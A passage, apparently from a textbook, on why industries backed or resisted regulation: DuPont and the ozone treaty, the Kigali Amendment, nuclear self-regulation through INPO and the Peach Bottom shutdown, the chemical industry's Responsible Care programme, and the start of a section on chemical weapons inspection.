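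Because the United States acted alone, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market and ended up with more factories than they needed. Large customers demanded discounts, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise in real terms. By the late 1970s the two most common CFCs earned little profit.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal. The pressure for regulation soon faded anyway, because new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected ozone loss to 2 to 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation.

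DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes by then, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped paying for the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price.

### Why DuPont changed its position in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about the cause. But the image of a hole in the sky attracted far more attention than a slow decline had. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts. One of them, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already sued the EPA and won a timetable for the agency to decide whether to regulate. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

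In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, examined how rising CFC production would affect the ozone layer. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Nearly every scenario they ran showed significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont announced its support for international limits that September, after the Alliance had done so.

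Even a freeze on CFCs would push customers toward substitutes, because in a growing market they would not design products around a chemical that might run short. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Making them would require difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could expect better margins.

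An example with invented figures shows why this market depended on a treaty. A $600 refrigerator contains 0.2 kilograms of coolant. At $1.50 a kilogram, the CFC costs 30 cents, and a substitute at $9 a kilogram costs $1.80. The extra $1.50 adds only a quarter of 1 per cent to the price. But a manufacturer that switched alone would still have to redesign its compressor, and its customers would get no more protection from the sun than anyone else. The chemical company's choice looks like this:

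| Situation | Annual sales | Profit per kilogram | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs stay legal and the company keeps selling them | 100 million kg of CFCs | $0.05 | $5 million |
| CFCs stay legal, but the company spends $300 million on a substitute plant | 100 million kg of CFCs, almost no substitutes | $0.05 | $5 million, with the $300 million wasted |
| Every country phases out CFCs | 50 million kg of substitutes | $1.50 | $75 million |

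With a worldwide phase-out, the plant would pay for itself in a little over four years. A ban in one country would create only part of the market and leave foreign companies free to sell CFCs everywhere else, as had happened with aerosols.

DuPont's CFC patents expired in the late 1940s, according to a 2003 article in Regulation, a Cato Institute magazine. This contradicts the popular claim that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision.

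DuPont officials wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within ten. The treaty's 50 per cent cut was a compromise. It required faster change than DuPont wanted, but the company no longer expected to avoid regulation and preferred the treaty to a stricter American law.

### Who wanted what in Montreal

| Party | Reason to support a treaty | Reason to resist |
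|---|---|---|
| DuPont and other large American producers | A world market for substitutes, and no repeat of the aerosol losses | Cuts might come before the substitutes were ready |
| European producers | The same market in the long run | They still sold CFCs for aerosols and feared that DuPont was ahead |
| Makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics | A timetable they could plan around | Redesign costs, and shortages for machines already in use |
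| American government | Fewer skin cancers, and limits on foreign producers too | Some officials opposed any new regulation |
| Developing countries | A share in the protection | Dearer cooling just as demand was growing |

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough. They accepted the case for limits, but only at levels that allowed some growth. The European Community proposed capping the capacity to make CFCs, which would have let its companies fill idle plants. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries first proposed an aerosol ban, which most of them already had in place. Each side therefore began with the rule that would burden it least. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

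Companies that used CFCs outnumbered the producers, but most had no strong reason to fight controls. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, and the companies mainly wanted enough time to switch. In Wilson's terms, the costs were spread thinly and a handful of producers stood to gain. Early in 1987, American senators introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs, which gave European governments another reason to settle.

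### How the treaty binds its members

The original treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required a 20 per cent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 per cent cut from mid-1998. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This clause reduced the risk of moving first, much like the minimum number of votes in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

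The treaty also lets a two-thirds majority of members speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covers, without each country having to ratify the change. The original cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, so members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1996.

Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later extended the ban to exports and to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Access to members' markets became a club benefit, and the threat to withhold it was credible because producers inside the treaty profited from the ban. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992. Every country has now joined the treaty, so the original trade ban no longer applies to anyone.

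Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join at first. Industrialised countries had used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, and developing countries saw no reason to pay to fix a problem they had not caused. Their consumption was growing so quickly, however, that the treaty could have failed without them.

The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $3 million but lowers its running costs by $1 million, the Fund might pay $2 million. The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they soon did.

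The Multilateral Fund lists a budget of $510 million for the following three years. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund is one of the clearest cases of a side payment winning over countries that could have blocked a regime.

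The side payment had supporters in rich countries. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the White House opposed the new fund in 1990 but gave way under pressure from Congress, allies, environmental groups and American industry. Companies that hoped to sell substitutes abroad had good reason to want foreign customers to be able to afford them. But the rich countries refused to make companies license their technology. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, because they could not compete in the new markets.

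Verification is the weakest part of the Montreal Protocol's original design. Governments report their production, imports and exports every year, and no international inspectors check the factories. When a country falls behind on its commitments, a committee usually works out a plan with it before anyone discusses penalties. This makes countries more willing to admit problems, but it does little to catch those that lie.

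Separate expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Many members of the technology panel have worked for companies that use the chemicals. These members have a stake in the panel's conclusions, but they also know which replacements work in a factory.

DuPont kept supporting the phase-out despite several setbacks. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, before DuPont could offer them a substitute. This undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also limited HCFCs, less damaging substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. A new American tax on CFCs, similar to the fee suggested for the leading producer in the two-company example, took some of the profit that producers would have made from scarcity.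 But by then DuPont had committed itself to substitutes, so delay would have hurt its new business. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to move faster.

The tax and the shrinking supply also made smuggling profitable. By the mid-1990s dealers were bringing illegal CFCs into the United States to refill old car air conditioners. In 1997 members agreed to require import and export licences, which made illegal shipments easier for customs officers to spot.

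### Profit, science or diplomacy

Benedick gives most of the credit to the negotiators and to scientists. He stresses that governments accepted real costs to prevent a danger that was still largely theoretical. He also says the ozone hole did not drive the talks, because nobody could yet explain it. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole was politically decisive even though it was unexplained. The accounts are partly compatible, since delegates could ignore the hole in their calculations while voters and campaigners at home did not.

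*Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, emphasises a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who worked in or advised the EPA, NASA and the UN Environment Programme. They shared an understanding of the problem and persuaded governments to accept it. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to formal assessments. An international scientific assessment in the mid-1980s left less room for credible disagreement. After 1987, the protocol's technology panels showed companies and governments that they could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than they had thought.

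Profit alone doesn't easily explain the timing. In 1980 DuPont already had poor margins and a list of possible substitutes, yet it fought the EPA and then stopped its research on substitutes. By 1986 the scientific evidence had changed and regulation had become more likely. Profit better explains why DuPont responded to the threat of regulation by backing a treaty, while some of its European competitors wanted to keep growing.

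The events of March 1988 are harder to interpret. At the start of the month Heckert told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than two weeks later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reported that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company executive later testified that nobody had, during that week, discussed the financial effect.

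The episode suggests that science determined how quickly DuPont acted, though the company could follow the evidence at little cost because it had substitutes to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and that managers knew the panel's report would bring the deadline forward. An ICI executive also saw the announcement as no great change.

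The United States would probably have adopted some controls even if DuPont had kept resisting, because they were in the national interest. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites EPA estimates that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would still have gained nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits for the same cost. By these estimates, it was better off making the cuts whatever other countries did, unlike any state in the ten-state example. The treaty's other mechanisms mattered more for countries with less to gain.

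Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. A single success can't prove that, because nobody can observe what would have happened if one had been missing. The history of another chemical suggests what happens when the industry has no profitable replacement.

### Exemptions for strawberry growers

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil before planting. It also destroys ozone, so members added it to the treaty in 1992. Rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for treating some goods for pests before shipping and for "critical uses" with no feasible alternative.

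California's strawberry growers and Florida's tomato growers relied heavily on methyl bromide. They expected a phase-out to bring higher costs or smaller harvests, with no new market in return. Competing farms in Mexico could keep using the gas until 2015. The growers were few, well organised and important to politicians in two large states, while the harm from their exemptions was spread across the world.

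The American government asked for large exemptions and got most of them. For 2005, the year American use was meant to end, members allowed the United States about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, up from a limit of 30 per cent the year before.

The "no feasible alternative" rule gave growers a reason to doubt every alternative. Growers and their government knew the most about local farming, so other countries found it hard to challenge their claims. One replacement, methyl iodide, was so toxic that its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after protests.

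But the exemptions shrank. Governments had to apply for them every year and justify the amounts to the technology panel. The American allowance had fallen below 1 per cent of the 1991 level by 2016, the last year the country received one. A permanent exemption might have been easier to negotiate but much harder to remove. The delay increased emissions of the gas, but the United States stayed in the treaty and growers gradually switched to alternatives.

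### Detecting illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which was widely used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since 2012, even though official reports showed almost no production. The team estimated the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent.

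The scientists could detect the emissions because CFC-11 breaks down at a fairly predictable rate. Suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas and 2 per cent of it breaks down each year. With no new emissions, the stock should fall by 100,000 tonnes in a year. If it falls by only 40,000, about 60,000 tonnes must have entered the atmosphere. Some of that leaks from old refrigerators and foam, so scientists have to estimate the leaks before concluding that anyone is making more.

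In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using wind patterns and air samples from nearby stations in South Korea and Japan. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted foam companies there, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and the companies thought they were unlikely to face serious punishment.

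China had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC production. The payment gave the government a reason to comply, but years later it gave a small foam workshop little reason to do the same. Whether the workshop complied depended on the price of the illegal chemical and the chance of a visit from local officials.

The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam companies and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The response was quick for an international regime, especially as no country imposed trade penalties. China had an international reputation to protect, and stopping some small workshops did little harm to its larger industries. Much of the rest of the increase was never traced to a source, partly because large areas of the world had no monitoring stations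 nearby.

### The Kigali Amendment and American industry

Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over the following three decades. Full implementation could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

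American chemical companies again expected to profit from the replacements. Honeywell and Chemours, a 2015 DuPont spinoff, had patented newer refrigerants called HFOs. When the EPA restricted HFCs under an older law, two HFC producers, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged the rule in court, and Honeywell and Chemours defended it. The challengers won in 2017, so supporters of the restrictions needed a new law.

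An industry-funded study estimated that ratifying the amendment would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. The estimate deserves caution because the sponsors wanted ratification, but it gave Republican politicians an argument for it that did not depend on climate policy. Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring an 85 per cent cut in HFCs by 2036, and President Trump signed it. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

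Support has been less steady among companies that buy the equipment. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to delay or loosen several limits on HFCs in new equipment. Supermarkets welcomed the change because new refrigeration systems are expensive. The trade association for air-conditioning manufacturers objected that companies had already retooled for the original dates. That investment gave those companies a reason to defend the rules.

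In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN's climate convention but not the Montreal Protocol. Business support is a plausible reason the United States stayed in the protocol, although the treaty's modest cost and its success in protecting the ozone layer may have mattered too.

By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The amendment's own ban on trade with countries that have not ratified it begins only in 2033, so for now those countries lose little by staying out.

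Funding is a more immediate problem. At their meeting in Kigali that month, members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this was new money, down from about $526 million in the previous three years. The treaty's technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

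Some companies may make up part of the difference. In Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, an official at UNIDO, a UN agency that runs projects for the Fund, says that companies begin investing their own money to protect market share once they know the options. But UNIDO has an interest in presenting its projects as successful, and smaller companies may find this much harder. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaign groups at the Kigali meeting also asked for stronger action against illegal and mislabelled refrigerants in Africa.

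### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December. In November 2025, its scientists presented preliminary findings that chlorine and bromine from the controlled chemicals were still declining in the lower atmosphere (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 6 November 2025*, 2025).

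The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in more than two decades, but the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic. They estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting material as it did in 2000.

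An exemption in the original treaty is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Companies may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, which are ingredients to turn into other products. Negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent of the material to escape. But feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). About 3.6 per cent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and at current rates this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

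Some of these feedstocks are used to make the HFOs that replace HFCs, so companies that profit from the Kigali Amendment also benefit from the exemption. Tighter limits would raise their costs without creating an obvious new market for them. Members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

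## Reactor operators and chemical makers: two attempts at self-regulation

DuPont could profit from a ban on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. American reactor owners in 1979 and chemical makers in 1984 had no such product, but each company stood to suffer for another's accident, so both industries tried to regulate themselves. The reactor owners founded a body that inspected its members and could put heavy pressure on careless ones, while the chemical makers let each company grade itself for more than a decade.

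### The institute that reactor owners founded

In March 1979 a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and ordered costly changes across the industry. A valve had stuck in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew how to handle it.

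President Carter's panel on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident recommended that the nuclear industry set up its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the owners' finances fairly well. Under a 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act, every owner could owe up to $5 million per reactor after an accident too large for private insurance, wherever it happened. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988. The owners also shared a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), so they helped pay for damage to one another's plants.

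INPO's inspection teams include specialists on loan from other companies, who know where operators tend to cut corners. The teams watch crews at work, compare the plant with the best in the industry, and present their findings to the company's chief executive. Around 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

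INPO gives each plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (the best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO shows them to the chief executives of its member companies at an annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant then has to face people who could lose a great deal of money because of that plant.

INPO cannot fine an owner or close a reactor. But the insurer NEIL sees INPO's reports and considers the ratings when setting premiums, and the NRC can shut a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

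### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors, was the hardest test of whether INPO's members would discipline a fellow member. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and reported them to the chief executive, James Everett. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, a 5, and Pate warned Everett in writing that its standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met Everett privately in April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power. That autumn the plant's rating rose to a 4.

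Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the crews and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw, and when that changed nothing, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

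The company mostly blamed the operators, but Pate and a panel of executives from other companies blamed headquarters. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked the company's executives. His spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO rated the plant a 5 again that month.

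In his letter to the board, dated 11 January 1988, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had. INPO also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, senior NRC officials and the plant's co-owners. Everett was still chief executive in February, when he signed the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Joseph Paquette had replaced him by September, as a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows. The first reactor restarted in April 1989.

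INPO's members were therefore willing to act against a fellow member, but they did so late. Private warnings had failed for more than two years, and INPO had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. By the time Pate wrote to the board, the plant was earning nothing and the NRC would decide when it could reopen, which probably made his criticism much harder to ignore. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases, whereas Peach Bottom was already shut down when Pate wrote to the board.

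### Did American reactors become safer?

A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. The drop is a reasonable sign of improved safety, because an automatic shutdown usually starts with a fault or a mistake. Average output rose from less than 60 per cent of the possible maximum to about 90 per cent over roughly two decades. No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

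INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. After 1979 the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant and required better training and emergency procedures. Companies also earned more when their reactors ran for longer, and they closed some of the worst reactors. All the owners joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem makes it hard to measure the effects of self-regulation in most concentrated industries.

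The system also failed badly at least once. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the cooling water. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the disaster made it more so. Industry polls cited by King and Lenox show that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones.

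The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American lobby, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, transport, the later use of products, and emergency planning with neighbours.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

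Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association offered help to slow members, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote.

### What happened to members' pollution

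Bhopal also led Congress to pass a law in 1986 that made factories report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

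In 1990 the companies in Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in their lines of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members. According to estimates in a shorter version of the study, published in the Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 onward than before, compared with an increase of only about 2 points for members.

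These results don't prove that the programme made any company worse. King and Lenox also compared each company's progress with that of others in its sector, and members again lagged. But this gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Their models explained less than 7 per cent of the overall variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

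Self-selection is another problem. A company may join because its plants are hard to clean up and it wants help or protection from criticism, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might give the whole company more reason to join, but would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

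A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that belonging to the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference is equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that cleaner techniques at one plant do not spread to the company's other plants, which is debatable. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of its tests. The conclusion that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution is therefore better supported than any particular estimate of the harm.

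### Accidents, and the arrival of auditors

The programme looks much better on accidents. The same two economists estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

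Self-interest plausibly explains the contrast. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and make the news. Most of the harm from ordinary emissions falls on other people, who may never learn where it came from. The safety code thus helped companies do what they already had good reason to do.

From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small benefits. But auditors mainly check whether a company has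 the management procedures it promised, and a company can have excellent procedures without cutting its emissions.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also had fewer planned government workplace-safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Companies got this club benefit for joining, regardless of how well they performed, so it helped meet the participation condition but did little for the compliance condition.

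More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that certain emissions and workers' injuries have fallen. A fall among members does not by itself show that the programme caused it, since emissions were also falling across the whole industry in the 1990s.

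### Why pressure worked better on reactor owners

Suppose 50 companies own one reactor each, and careful maintenance costs $4 million a year per reactor and lowers that reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident by one in 5,000. An accident would cost the owner $4 billion and each of the other 49 companies $1 billion. On average, the maintenance saves the owner $0.8 million a year and the other companies a combined $9.8 million. The group would gain from the maintenance, but the owner is $3.2 million a year better off skipping it.

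If inspectors would notice the neglect 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of more than $4 million would deter the owner. If they would notice it only 5 per cent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $64 million. Without a penalty, better inspection changes nothing, which may help explain why certification had so little effect on chemical makers.

The two industries differed on almost everything that matters in this example:

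| | Reactor owners | Chemical makers in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies in the programme** | About 50 at first, and 26 by 2010 | 130 in 1990, and 160 by 1996 |
| **Companies outside it** | None | Most of the industry's companies, though mainly smaller ones |
| **Who checked performance** | INPO staff and specialists from other plants | The company itself |
| **Cost of a bad result** | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance, trouble with the NRC | An offer of help |
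| **Other work of the body in charge** | Training and sharing lessons from accidents | Lobbying the government |

Competition mattered too. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they could help another company run its reactor without losing customers. Chemical companies, by contrast, competed for the same buyers. King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

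The oil industry faced some of the same difficulties when it considered copying INPO. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, testified to President Obama's commission on the disaster. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any similar body for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Oil companies guard their drilling methods from competitors, and the commission titled the safety culture chapter of its report *Safety is not proprietary*. The industry opened a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group.

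### Should the public see the ratings?

People who lived near Peach Bottom did not know that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown. Critics say this secrecy protects companies from lawsuits, investors and voters. A campaign group associated with Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, sued for INPO reports held by the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such information public.

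INPO's defenders reply that inspection depends on candour. An operator who expects a lawyer to read his account of a mistake will probably admit less. Companies would also contest every criticism if a bad rating could lower their share price, and inspectors on loan might hesitate to damage another company in public. The argument is strong for keeping individual accounts of mistakes private, but weaker for hiding a plant's overall rating. Confidentiality also did not guarantee candour at Peach Bottom, where the company at first refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators.

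The secrecy does less harm to the public when an independent regulator inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. The NRC's report on Peach Bottom in June 1986 made many of the same criticisms as INPO. But the regulator also has to stand up to the industry. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The NRC also relied on INPO to approve training programmes instead of writing binding rules, until a court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required it to do more.

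In 2026 the NRC was rewriting its regulations under an executive order from President Trump. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised to apply the principles of an INPO document on continuous improvement within the agency, and defined success as "shovels in the ground" for new reactors, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A regulator can reasonably learn from the industry it oversees, but a more lenient NRC could also weaken the industry's control over its own members. Executives heed INPO's private warnings partly because they fear what the NRC might do next.

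## Chemical and biological weapons: why one industry accepted inspection and another resisted

The Chemical Manufacturers Association let its members assess their own compliance under Responsible Care, but it accepted much tougher checks to prevent chemical weapons. It helped write the rules that allow foreign inspectors to enter American plants, and in 1997 it lobbied the Senate to approve those rules. In 2001 the United States rejected a similar inspection system for biological weapons, after American drug companies had spent years trying to limit it.

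Governments had much the same security aim in banning chemical and biological weapons. A factory that makes pesticides or vaccines can often make weapons too, so a ban is hard to trust unless somebody checks the factories. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned poison gas and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry out inspections.

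### How inspectors check chemical plants

The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how close each one is to a weapon and how widely industry uses it. A further category covers most other organic chemicals. At a hearing on 15 April 1997, Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, estimated how many American plants or companies each category would affect (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

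| Category | What it contains | What brings a plant under the rules | American plants or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and ingredients with little or no commercial use | Making or using even small amounts | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Direct ingredients of weapons with limited commercial uses | Usually one tonne made or used | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Less direct ingredients with wide commercial uses | Making more than 30 tonnes | About 100 |
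| Other organic chemicals | Almost everything else in organic chemistry | Making more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

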